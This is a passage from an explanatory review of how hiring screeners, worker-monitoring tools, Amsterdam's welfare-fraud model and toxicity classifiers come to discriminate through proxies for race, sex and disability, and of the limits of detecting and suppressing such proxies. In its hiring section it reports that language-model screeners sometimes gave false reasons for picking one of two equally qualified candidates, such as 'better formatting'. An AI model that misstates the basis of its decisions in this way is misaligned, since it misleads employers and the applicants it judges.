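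The average gap also understates how often the name changed the decision, because decisions favouring Black names and decisions favouring white names largely cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, selected only one of the two applicants for an interview in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. It favoured the Black name in roughly 2,180 of these and the white name in the other 1,460.

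### What a name swap can show about proxies

A name swap is a good test of whether a model uses names. Everything else on the two résumés is the same, so only the name can explain a consistent difference between the decisions. But the test can't detect any other proxy for the same reason. A model that rejected everyone with a career gap would pass, because either both résumés in a pair have a gap or neither does.

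Real applicants also differ in languages, hobbies and dialect, which influenced models in the Singapore study and in Törnberg's tests. An employer could eliminate the gap in Gao and colleagues' test by deleting names, but these other cues would remain.

Results can also depend on the prompt. Gao and colleagues gave the models only the employer's name, job title, location and advertisement date. Karvonen and Marks found much larger gaps when they added details about a company. An employer should therefore run the test with its own prompts and job descriptions, and vary other cues as well as names.

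### Separating qualifications from proxies

Comparing average scores for real women and men would include every proxy, but also differences in relevant qualifications. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to separate the two. They created 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations, using US population data to reproduce the way that education, experience, names and places of residence vary with sex, race and age. They then asked language models to score each résumé from 0 to 100 and divided the effect of sex or race on the score into three parts:

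total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Here the qualifications are education and years of experience, and the proxies are the applicant's name and state of residence. The effect of sex through qualifications is how much men's average score would change if they had the education and experience they would have had as women and everything else stayed the same. Because qualifications and state of residence can affect each other, the researchers calculate this effect once with men's names and states of residence and once with women's, then average the results.

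The three parts can cancel out. Suppose being a man adds 2 points directly and 1 point through qualifications, but subtracts 3 points through name and address. Women and men then have the same average score, and the model would appear to ignore sex if we compared only outcomes.

Yu and colleagues ran 120 tests, covering different combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute. Some of the patterns they found overlap:

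- In 53 tests, qualifications and proxies both had a significant effect.
- In 6, only qualifications did, so the disparity might be defensible.
- In 6, only proxies did.
- In 6, direct and indirect effects cancelled out and left no significant total effect.

In 49 of the 80 tests without a photograph, they also found a significant direct effect, although the résumés did not state the applicant's sex or race. They conclude that the models inferred these attributes from other details and used them. The label "direct" is puzzling because a model that reads only text can learn an applicant's sex only from details such as the name, which the researchers class as a proxy. One possible explanation is that they grouped variables with many values into broader categories for their calculations. If they grouped names this way, information lost in the grouping could show up as a direct effect. The finding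 still suggests that the models responded to something other than education and experience, but it is uncertain how much of the effect was direct and how much came through proxies.

Photographs made matters worse in some cases. Adding one noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

The method also requires someone to decide which features count as qualifications. Yu and colleagues include years of experience, so a penalty for time away from work would probably appear as a legitimate effect. Someone who considers career gaps a proxy for sex could classify experience differently. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on models with a deliberately planted bias, which would be the best way to find out whether it assigns effects to the right path.

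### Whether screeners choose the better candidate

A hiring tool can satisfy the four-fifths rule without identifying qualified applicants. Choosing by lottery, for example, would satisfy it on average. Raghavan and colleagues warn about a subtler problem called differential validity, where a tool ranks members of one group more accurately than members of another. Such a tool could pass equal shares of women and men while selecting the men accurately and the women almost at random.

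It is hard to measure how well a screener chooses, because employers never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. Castleman and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better. They had language models write a résumé that met the requirements of each of 186 real job descriptions. They then made a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications, or a stronger one by adding one to three preferred qualifications. Nine models compared the résumés and could choose either candidate or neither.

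The table shows how often six of the models chose the better candidate. Where there are two figures, they are for résumés written by two different language models.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
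| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

For most models, over 80% of errors were failures to choose anyone. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the worse candidate in 65% of its errors. Accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points when the researchers started from anonymised real résumés posted on Reddit, so the figures in the table are probably optimistic. But all nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer and larger ones generally did better.

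The models made more mistakes with equally qualified candidates, where the right answer was to choose neither. When the résumés also contained signs of race and sex, most models still chose someone in more than 10% of pairs. With explicit signs, such as an award from a professional association for a particular group, they wrongly preferred a white man 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for candidates from the other groups. The models sometimes gave false reasons. For example, a model might describe the candidates as equally qualified, then choose one for "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

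Proxies have the most influence in close decisions like these, because little else separates the candidates. Such decisions are probably common when hundreds of people apply for the same job. Castleman and colleagues argue that a model should decline to choose in these cases, but many real systems must produce a ranking. When the researchers removed the option to decline, several models chose white men less often than other equally qualified candidates, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The differences were smaller or reversed for a sales role that required German, so an employer can't assume that a model that treats groups equally for one vacancy will do so for the next.

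## Monitoring: workers, benefit claimants and online speech

Monitoring software scores the same people repeatedly, using keystrokes, benefit records or social media posts, whereas a hiring tool usually scores an applicant once for each job. Its flags can lead to a warning, an investigation or the removal of a post.

Repeated measurements can turn a weak proxy into a strong one. Suppose 5% of a company's staff attend Friday prayers at a mosque. They take a long midday break on four Fridays out of five, while their colleagues do so on one in five. A long Friday break is four times as likely for someone who attends, so seeing one raises the probability that a worker attends from 5% to 17%. If each Friday is independent, three long breaks in a row are 4³ = 64 times as likely for someone who attends, and seeing them raises the probability to 77%. An auditor who tested only a single day's data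 would greatly underestimate how well the breaks predict attendance.

### Errors among people nobody checks

An organisation that monitors people usually investigates only those it flags, so it finds out about some of its false alarms but seldom about the cases it missed. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that Rotterdam used a model with 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills, to flag about 1,000 of its 30,000 welfare recipients each year as the riskiest. Mistakes by the other 29,000 never entered the city's data unless something else prompted a check.

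Selective checking can make groups with the same error rate appear different. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 claimants, and 6% of each group have a serious error in their claims. Investigators check 300 people from one group and 100 from the other, chosen at random, and find 18 errors and 6. A model trained on all 2,000 records, with unchecked claimants counted as error-free, will estimate that the first group is three times as risky. If the model has proxies for group membership, its scores will direct more checks to the first group, and the errors investigators find there will seem to confirm the scores.

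Training only on investigated cases avoids this mistake in the example, because 6% of the people checked in each group had errors. But real investigators don't choose at random, so the people they check may differ from everyone else in ways that the records don't show. A better remedy is to investigate a random sample that includes people the model rates as low-risk. The drawback is that some people go through an investigation even though nothing about their claim looked wrong.

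### What activity data can reveal about workers

*Data Justice Stories* (2022) describes WorkSmart, a product that takes screenshots of employees' computers and calculates "focus scores" and "intensity scores" from their keystrokes and use of apps. Published measurements of how well such data reveal protected attributes are hard to find, but they could plausibly do so in several ways. Periods without keyboard or mouse activity may be longer for people who need to rest because of a chronic illness, or who dictate instead of typing. Arthritis can slow typing. Frequent short breaks may point to pregnancy or diabetes, and breaks at fixed times to daily prayers. A parent may log off when school ends and return in the evening, and since women still do more childcare, that pattern is also a proxy for sex.

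A later start, more breaks and several mornings away might together suggest that a worker is pregnant before she has told anyone.

Workers may not know what the software measures or what counts as too low a score. In *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), a worker learned only from colleagues who had been in trouble that he had to stay at 85% productivity or risk removal from his project. A manager at a construction company didn't tell workers that its vehicles were tracked by GPS because she thought that knowing would make them anxious. Someone who doesn't know about a threshold can't explain that a medical condition keeps them below it.

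### One feature from detection to flag rates

A hypothetical employer has 2,000 workers, 200 of whom have a disability. Its software flags anyone who averages more than 60 idle minutes a day.

| Rule | Flagged, workers with a disability | Flagged, other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 idle minutes | 80 of 200 (40%) | 180 of 1,800 (10%) |
| 20 minutes above own recent average | 16 of 200 (8%) | 126 of 1,800 (7%) |

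Under the 60-minute rule, people with a disability make up 31% of the workers flagged but only 10% of the workforce. They are four times as likely as their colleagues to have a long idle time. Sharma's proxy test would identify the feature as a proxy at B = 3, where the threshold is 25%, but not at B = 19, where it is 68%. The test requires data on who has a disability, which would be safer for an outside auditor to collect than for managers to hold.

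**Adjustment.** To use distribution repair, the employer would need each worker's disability status every time the software ran. The employer could instead compare each worker's idle time with their own average over the previous three months, and flag a rise of 20 minutes. Someone who always needs more rest would have a higher average, so the software wouldn't flag them for it, and the employer wouldn't have to know the reason.

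The new rule flags 8% of workers with a disability and 7% of the others. The four-fifths rule is a poor test of this difference because it compares rates of favourable outcomes, which here means not being flagged. If the software flagged 8% of one group and 2% of another, it would flag the first group four times as often but still pass, because the ratio of the unflagged rates would be 92/98, or 0.94. An auditor should therefore also compare the flag rates directly.

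The adjustment can also move the problem to another group. Pregnancy changes a worker's habits within a few months, so a rule based on changes in habits may flag more pregnant workers than a fixed limit would. If 40 of the workers were newly pregnant, the 60-minute rule might flag 10 of them and the new rule 24. The employer would have to repeat the check for each protected attribute, and again as conditions change. It should also test whether flagged workers get less done. If it can measure their output directly, it may not need to measure idle time.

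There appear to be no published trials of proxy suppression in worker monitoring. Regulators' findings from 2025 or 2026 on whether activity data act as proxies for protected attributes are also hard to find. Earlier penalties were for the surveillance itself. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026) cites news reports that France fined Amazon $35 million in 2024 for "excessively intrusive" monitoring of warehouse staff, and that H&M was fined in 2020 for employee surveillance that broke European data protection law.

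### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

The evidence about benefit claimants is much better, because Amsterdam tested a model on real applications and let journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* examine it. Their story is *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019, the year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

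Smart Check predicted which welfare applications deserved investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city wanted them to investigate fewer people but find errors more often. The model used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It was an explainable boosting machine, which largely adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so officials can see what raised a score.

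The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also left out postcodes, because postcodes can reveal ethnicity. An advisory council that included benefit recipients had objected to some of the variables, such as year of birth. According to the city's research site openresearch.amsterdam, the developers removed potentially discriminatory variables in response. The council still wanted the project stopped, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing so much personal data.

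Smart Check was trained on 3,400 earlier investigations, so it was a clear case of selective checking. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

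### The first bias test and the reweighting

The city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The figures below compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under this version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
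| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row points in the opposite direction from the others because about 60% of non-Dutch applications were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That measure is also more practical because it requires checking only the people the model flags, while the measure in the third row also requires knowing how many of the people it didn't flag did not warrant investigation.

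By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Removing postcodes and nationality had therefore not been enough to prevent bias. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

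To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, making some past cases count more than others. A common method is to choose weights that make the label independent of the group. Suppose there are 100 Western and 100 non-Western cases, with 40 and 60 of them labelled worth investigating. Each Western case with that label gets a weight of 50/40 = 1.25, and each non-Western one gets 50/60 = 0.83. The remaining cases get 0.83 if Western and 1.25 if non-Western. Half of each group's total weight is now on cases labelled worth investigating, so a feature such as the number of addresses no longer helps the model merely by tracking nationality. The city raised and lowered the weights in the same directions, though its exact formula may have differed.

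Reweighting needs people's nationality only during training. It almost equalized the shares of Western and non-Western applicants who were wrongly flagged. However, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened, and the city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that the model could still discriminate against people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women.

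### What the live pilot found

The city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications in 2023, this time with real consequences. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

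The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to work better than the old method in the final evaluation and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim about performance is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's figures, which come from outcome data the city supplied. Neither account is certain, because the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

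"Inconclusive" is a reasonable description of the bias, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so the reversal may have been partly random. But the city had promised to prevent discrimination, and it couldn't show that it had.

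The model flagged too many applicants because half the cases in its training data deserved investigation, a higher share than among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse notes that the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the cut-off score from 0.56, but the reversal of the bias would have been harder to fix.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte. It went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still states the result from before the pilot,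 that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### How toxicity classifiers learned to penalise a dialect

Social media platforms use toxicity classifiers to find abusive posts. These models learn from posts that people have labelled, often without seeing who wrote them or what came before. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) summarises a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which found that toxic labels in widely used data sets correlated with features of African American English. Models trained on these data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to call it offensive, so some of the labels were biased. *Racial Bias in Hate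 Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found that classifiers trained on each of five Twitter data sets flagged tweets in the dialect more often than tweets in standard English.

The way researchers collect posts can make this worse. One widely used set of 25,000 tweets came from a search for swear words and slurs. In its test portion, 97% of the tweets that a dialect detector identified as African American English were labeled toxic. Such data contains hardly any harmless examples of the dialect, so a model trained on it can reduce its errors by treating the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity.

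*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the others, and changing the cut-off didn't remove the disparity. Some of the gap may have been justified, because the study assumed that all the tweets were harmless and the two sets differed in content. Törnberg's study avoids this problem by using matched texts, and the language models it tested were still 9 percentage points more likely, on average, to call the African American English version toxic.

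### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training to hide the dialect in the classifier's representation of each tweet. They first trained the classifier normally, then added an adversary that guessed the dialect and changed the classifier's objective to

L = α L(toxicity) + (1 − α) L(adversary's guess, 0.5)

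The last term is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% chance of being in African American English. Setting α = 0.05 put most of the weight on hiding the dialect. The table shows how often the classifier flagged harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive. The 20,000 extra tweets had no toxicity labels, so the researchers assumed they were harmless.

| Training data | Tested on | Before | After |
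|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tweets | Same data set | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| 100,000 tweets | 20,000 extra tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| 25,000 tweets | Same data set | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| 25,000 tweets | 20,000 extra tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method helped with the larger data set and reduced overall accuracy by only about one point, from 81.2% to 80.3%. It failed with the smaller one, which was collected with swear words and slurs. Xia and colleagues point out that its test portion contained only 49 harmless tweets in the dialect, so the rise in the false positive rate from 38.3% to 42.6% amounts to about two tweets. The small sample can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose slightly on the 20,000 extra tweets. Hiding a dialect probably can't help a model recognize harmless speech in that dialect when the training data contain so little of it.

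Part of the dialect signal also survived. The adversary's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points, and when the researchers continued training to remove more of the signal, the classifier became much worse at detecting abuse.

### Correcting the labels worked better

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several other fixes on the larger data set. In debiased training, the researchers train the main model alongside a simple model that predicts toxicity from dialect alone, so the main model gains less from relying on dialect. They discard the simple model after training. Another fix trains the classifier on only the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to classify.

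The researchers also tried correcting the labels. They used the language model GPT-3 to translate tweets labelled toxic from African American English into the English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier classified the translation as harmless, they relabelled the original tweet as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers reviewed 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average.

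They then tested each version on 12,000 new tweets by people who had stated their race. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much more often the classifier flagged tweets by African American authors than tweets by white authors.

| Training method | Harmless tweets in the dialect called toxic | Gap between authors, new tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 5.4 |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 5.1 |
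| Hardest third of the data | 13.7% | 5.3 |
| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 5.0 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 3.7 |

Training on the hardest third seemed to bring a real improvement on the original test data but made almost no difference on the new tweets, where even training on a random third did slightly better. Training on corrected labels helped on both datasets. The last column is based on the assumption that Black and white authors are equally likely to write something toxic, since nobody had labelled the new tweets. Zhou and colleagues warn against using their translation method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little of the dialect's variety. They recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect as annotators.

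### Language models as moderators

Platforms are now replacing older classifiers with language models that apply a written policy to each post. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight such systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed as expressions of pride or friendship. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. All did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities, where nearly every score was below zero.

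The annotators had to assume that each author belonged to the group, which a moderator often can't know, and the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well behind those of late 2026. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its purpose is to screen requests to chatbots. Even so, the results give little reason to think that replacing a classifier with a language model is enough to solve the problem. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) similarly found that five commercial moderation services too often flagged reclaimed slurs and posts about Black people, while missing hate speech that used coded language.

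Changing the written policy improved some models' results, but not always because they became better at distinguishing reclaimed language from hateful language. When Chance and Chang changed the policy given to Google's ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed language, its F1 for recognising such language rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation also fell for hateful uses, by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. A platform that made this change would silence fewer people but miss more abuse. Sabadin and colleagues found a related problem in tests across 11 languages. If they counted only false positives, the language a system handled worst could appear to get the fairest treatment, because a system that flags nothing has no false positives even though it misses all abuse.

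### Whether the corrections held up in use

Amsterdam's pilot is the only live test among these cases. Its correction had balanced the flags on earlier applications but failed to do so on new ones. The closest equivalent for online speech is Zhou and colleagues' test on new tweets, where most of the improvements nearly vanished but the one from corrected labels lasted. That test is weaker evidence than a live trial because it doesn't show which posts a platform would have removed or whether users would have changed how they wrote. There is no comparable result for worker monitoring.

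The label corrections may have lasted because they addressed a cause of the bias, whereas Amsterdam's weights adjusted the balance between two groups in one set of old investigations. New applicants can differ from the people in those files in ways that upset the balance. The city had tested its first model without consequences for anyone. If it had tested the reweighted model the same way on new applications, it might have discovered the reversal before investigators acted on the flags.

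## Limits of proxy detection and suppression

More testing might have prevented some of the failures described in earlier sections, such as the reversal of the bias in Amsterdam. Better engineering helps less with limits that come from mathematics, missing records or disagreement about what is fair.

### Too many combinations to check

Thirty features form more than a billion possible sets (2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823), and a computer testing a thousand sets a second would need 12 days to check them all. With 60 features, it would need about 37 million years. HireVue says its method uses 16,000 features.

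Besides being slow, testing every combination of the 30 features would produce many false alarms. Even if none of the features revealed anything about sex, a test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate would flag more than 50 million combinations. Tschantz warns of "proxy fishing", because an auditor can measure the link between a feature and a protected attribute in so many ways, and in so many subgroups, that many features will look like proxies in at least one test. He suggests that auditors concentrate on the features with the most capacity, or on those that a model can be shown to use.

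Training one classifier to predict the protected attribute from all the features avoids the need to list combinations of features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* uses this method on Adult and Compas, and also reports an AUC of 0.985 for predicting race in data on crime in US communities and 0.998 for predicting sex in a set of chest X-rays. A high AUC shows that a proxy exists but does not identify the features that form it, and X-rays have no columns to inspect.

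To weaken the proxies, the same paper repeatedly removed the column most strongly linked to the attribute and retrained the classifier, until its predictions were no better than chance. Biased labels then did less harm. But this procedure would leave the two columns in the coin-toss example until last, because neither correlates with sex alone. An auditor could instead delete each column in turn and see whether the classifier gets worse. That would catch the coin-toss columns, since the classifier needs both, but miss two columns that duplicate each other, since the classifier can still use the one that remains.

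Deleting the same feature can make a model more or less fair depending on the other features it has, so even a complete list of proxies wouldn't tell an engineer what to delete. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves this under mild conditions, measuring fairness by comparing the groups' error rates. Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. Adding a feature that halves its mistakes about men would create a gap of five points. If the model had been wrongly rejecting 15% of qualified men, and the feature had reduced this to 10%, adding it would have closed a gap instead.

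An organisation can often suppress a proxy without knowing which features make it up. A penalty such as HSIC acts on the whole representation, and a comparison of selection rates detects the effect of any combination of features. But someone still needs to know the features to judge whether they are a legitimate basis for the decision.

### What a failed probe proves

When one probe fails to detect a protected characteristic, a different probe, more training data or another population may still reveal it. New classifiers recovered race from tweets after adversarial training had apparently hidden it, and a decision tree can identify sex in some data where every linear probe fails.

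A failure would mean much more if it held for every possible probe. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) proves that if no classifier can guess the protected attribute well from a representation, no decision based on that representation can select the groups at very different rates. The reason is that any decision can double as a guess. In the career-gap example, someone could guess "woman" for every applicant the employer rejects and "man" for everyone else. This guess is wrong for the 60% of women who pass and the 10% of men who don't, an average error of 35%. In general,

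difference in selection rates ≤ 1 − 2 × (lowest achievable average error)

With an error of 35%, the limit is 0.3, which equals the difference between the pass rates of women (60%) and men (90%).

Nobody knows the lowest error a probe could achieve. If an auditor's best probe is wrong 45% of the time, the formula gives a limit of 10 percentage points. But if an untried probe would be wrong only 40% of the time, the real limit is 20 points. An auditor should try several kinds of probe, as Akbari and colleagues did, and treat the best result as a minimum estimate of what the data reveal. The limit also applies only to the population tested, so an employer has to repeat the test when its applicants change.

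### When nobody recorded race

Most of these tests require each person's protected attribute, which lenders and employers often don't have. In the United States, they can estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) calls the method "ubiquitous" and notes that Meta adopted a version of it to reduce racial bias in advertising, as part of a settlement with the US government. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) gives the formula:

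P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

Census data show how likely people with a given surname are to be of each race, and how likely people of each race are to live in a given neighbourhood. If 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, the surname alone gives odds of 40 to 60 that the applicant is Black. If a Black American is also 15 times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the address multiplies those odds by 15, to 600 to 60, or a probability of 91%.

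*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) reports that using both surname and address works better than using either one in many data sets. But the BISG formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This can't be quite right, because an Asian American named Nguyen and one named Patel don't have the same chance of living in a given neighbourhood. The improved version of BISG adds voter records that show which surnames are common in which places.

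Other errors are harder to fix. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024), which discusses BISG for measuring bias at LinkedIn, cites evidence that the method works less well for younger people and criticism that its few racial categories hide differences between smaller groups. Surnames and addresses are also little help to an auditor estimating disability or sexual orientation.

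Imputed labels can make a proxy look weaker than it is. In Sharma's example, an estimator assigns every member of a group a 0.9 probability of belonging to it and everyone else 0.1. In a region of a feature where 95% of people belong to the group, the average estimate is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. If the group is half of the population and B is 19, the threshold is 0.95, so the feature wrongly passes.

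Sharma's remedy is to lower the threshold to 0.86, using the same calculation. This requires a sample of people whose race is known, and it assumes that the estimator's errors are unrelated to the feature. The assumption fails for ZIP codes when the estimates come from BISG, which uses people's addresses. The correction is therefore unreliable for one of the features people most often suspect of being proxies.

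### How imputed race shrinks a measured gap

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) reports that errors in race imputed by BISG often correlate with the outcome and generally make racial disparities look smaller.

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods. One group is 90% Black and 10% white, and the other is 10% Black and 90% white. The lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants in both places, a gap of 20 points. An auditor who knows only the addresses sees approval rates of 62% and 78%. Weighting each applicant by the probability that they are Black gives an estimated Black approval rate of 0.9 × 62% + 0.1 × 78% = 63.6%. The estimated white rate is 76.4%, so the gap appears to be only 12.8 points.

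In this example, the race probabilities inferred from addresses are perfectly calibrated, but the auditor can't tell Black and white neighbours apart. The estimate would be exactly right if approval depended only on the neighbourhood, so the method is least accurate when a lender treats neighbours of different races differently.

McCartan and colleagues' correction, called BIRDiE, uses surnames to estimate this hidden difference. Suppose that in one neighbourhood, 70% of applicants with one surname are Black, and the lender approves 66% of all applicants with that surname. For another surname, the figures are 20% and 76%. The first surname's Black share is 50 points higher and its approval rate is 10 points lower, which implies that the approval rate for Black applicants is 20 points lower than for white applicants. BIRDiE applies this basic idea in a fuller statistical model. In a test on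 North Carolina voters, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

The correction assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race, address and other recorded characteristics are known. That may be reasonable for party registration, but it is much less safe for a résumé screener, whose output may depend on the surname itself.

### The cost of equal selection rates

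Simai and colleagues acknowledge that, even with perfect records, erasing a protected attribute also removes some information about real qualifications if the two are linked. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) calculate the minimum error of a yes/no prediction that is independent of group.

Suppose the labels show that 50% of men and 30% of women are qualified, and a model accepts the same share, q, of each group. If it accepts 40 of 100 men, it must make at least 10 mistakes, because 50 are qualified and it can't accept them all. By the same reasoning, each group's error rate is at least the distance between the share who are qualified and the share accepted:

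men's error ≥ |0.5 − q| and women's error ≥ |0.3 − q|

The distance from 0.5 to q plus the distance from q to 0.3 is at least the distance from 0.5 to 0.3, which is 0.2. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.2, whatever algorithm the employer uses.

| Share of each group accepted | Men's minimum error | Women's minimum error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
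| 50% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 40% |

At least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. If the selection rates are allowed to differ, the minimum sum of the two error rates falls by the difference. For example, accepting 45% of men and 36% of women would just satisfy the four-fifths rule and lower the minimum to 0.11.

The bound describes the best possible model, and real models may lose much less accuracy by moving towards parity because they already make many mistakes. Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult dataset, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, so the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.197 under parity. An ordinary neural network's error rates summed to 0.275, and its selection rates differed by 18.9 points. Adversarial training cut the difference to 3.2 points and raised the sum only to 0.295. With a penalty ten times as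 heavy, the difference fell only to 2.8 points, while the sum rose to 0.360.

### If the labels are biased

The argument assumes that the labels are correct. Suppose that half of the women and half of the men are qualified, but prejudiced managers recognised only 30% of the women as qualified. A model that accepts exactly the qualified people in both groups makes no real mistakes, but measured against the managers' labels, it is wrong about 20% of the women.

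Zhao and Gordon's inequality still holds for those labels, but the "error" it requires now reflects the managers' prejudice. An employer therefore can't use a loss of accuracy on suspect ratings as proof that parity is harmful. It also can't assume that the true base rates are equal, so it needs a better measure of performance.

If the labels are sound, the employer could give up equal selection rates and aim for equalised odds. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that some alternatives to parity don't rule out a perfect predictor. But suppose an imperfect model satisfies equalised odds by accepting 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in each group. If 50% of men and 30% of women are qualified, 80% of the men it accepts are qualified, but only 63% of the women. Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, no imperfect yes/no classifier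 can equalise both its error rates and the share of accepted people who are qualified.

The conflict is worst when the attribute almost determines the label. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, prove that

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; A) + H(Y | A)

The information that the representation Z contains about the label Y is at most the information Z contains about the protected attribute A plus the uncertainty about Y that remains once A is known. If sex fully determined the label in the training data, that uncertainty would be zero, so a representation with no information about sex would be useless for predicting the label.

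Li and colleagues tested six methods on recognising blond hair in photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. In the training photographs, every woman was blond and no man was. On a balanced test set, the six methods were right 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 66% for ordinary training. An employer that had hardly ever hired women for a job would face a similar problem, and collecting examples that break the pattern would probably help more than improving the algorithm.

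### Parity through irrelevant traits

Some training methods use the protected attribute to equalise selection rates but withhold it from the finished model. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that a hiring model trained this way can reach parity by rewarding traits irrelevant to the job.

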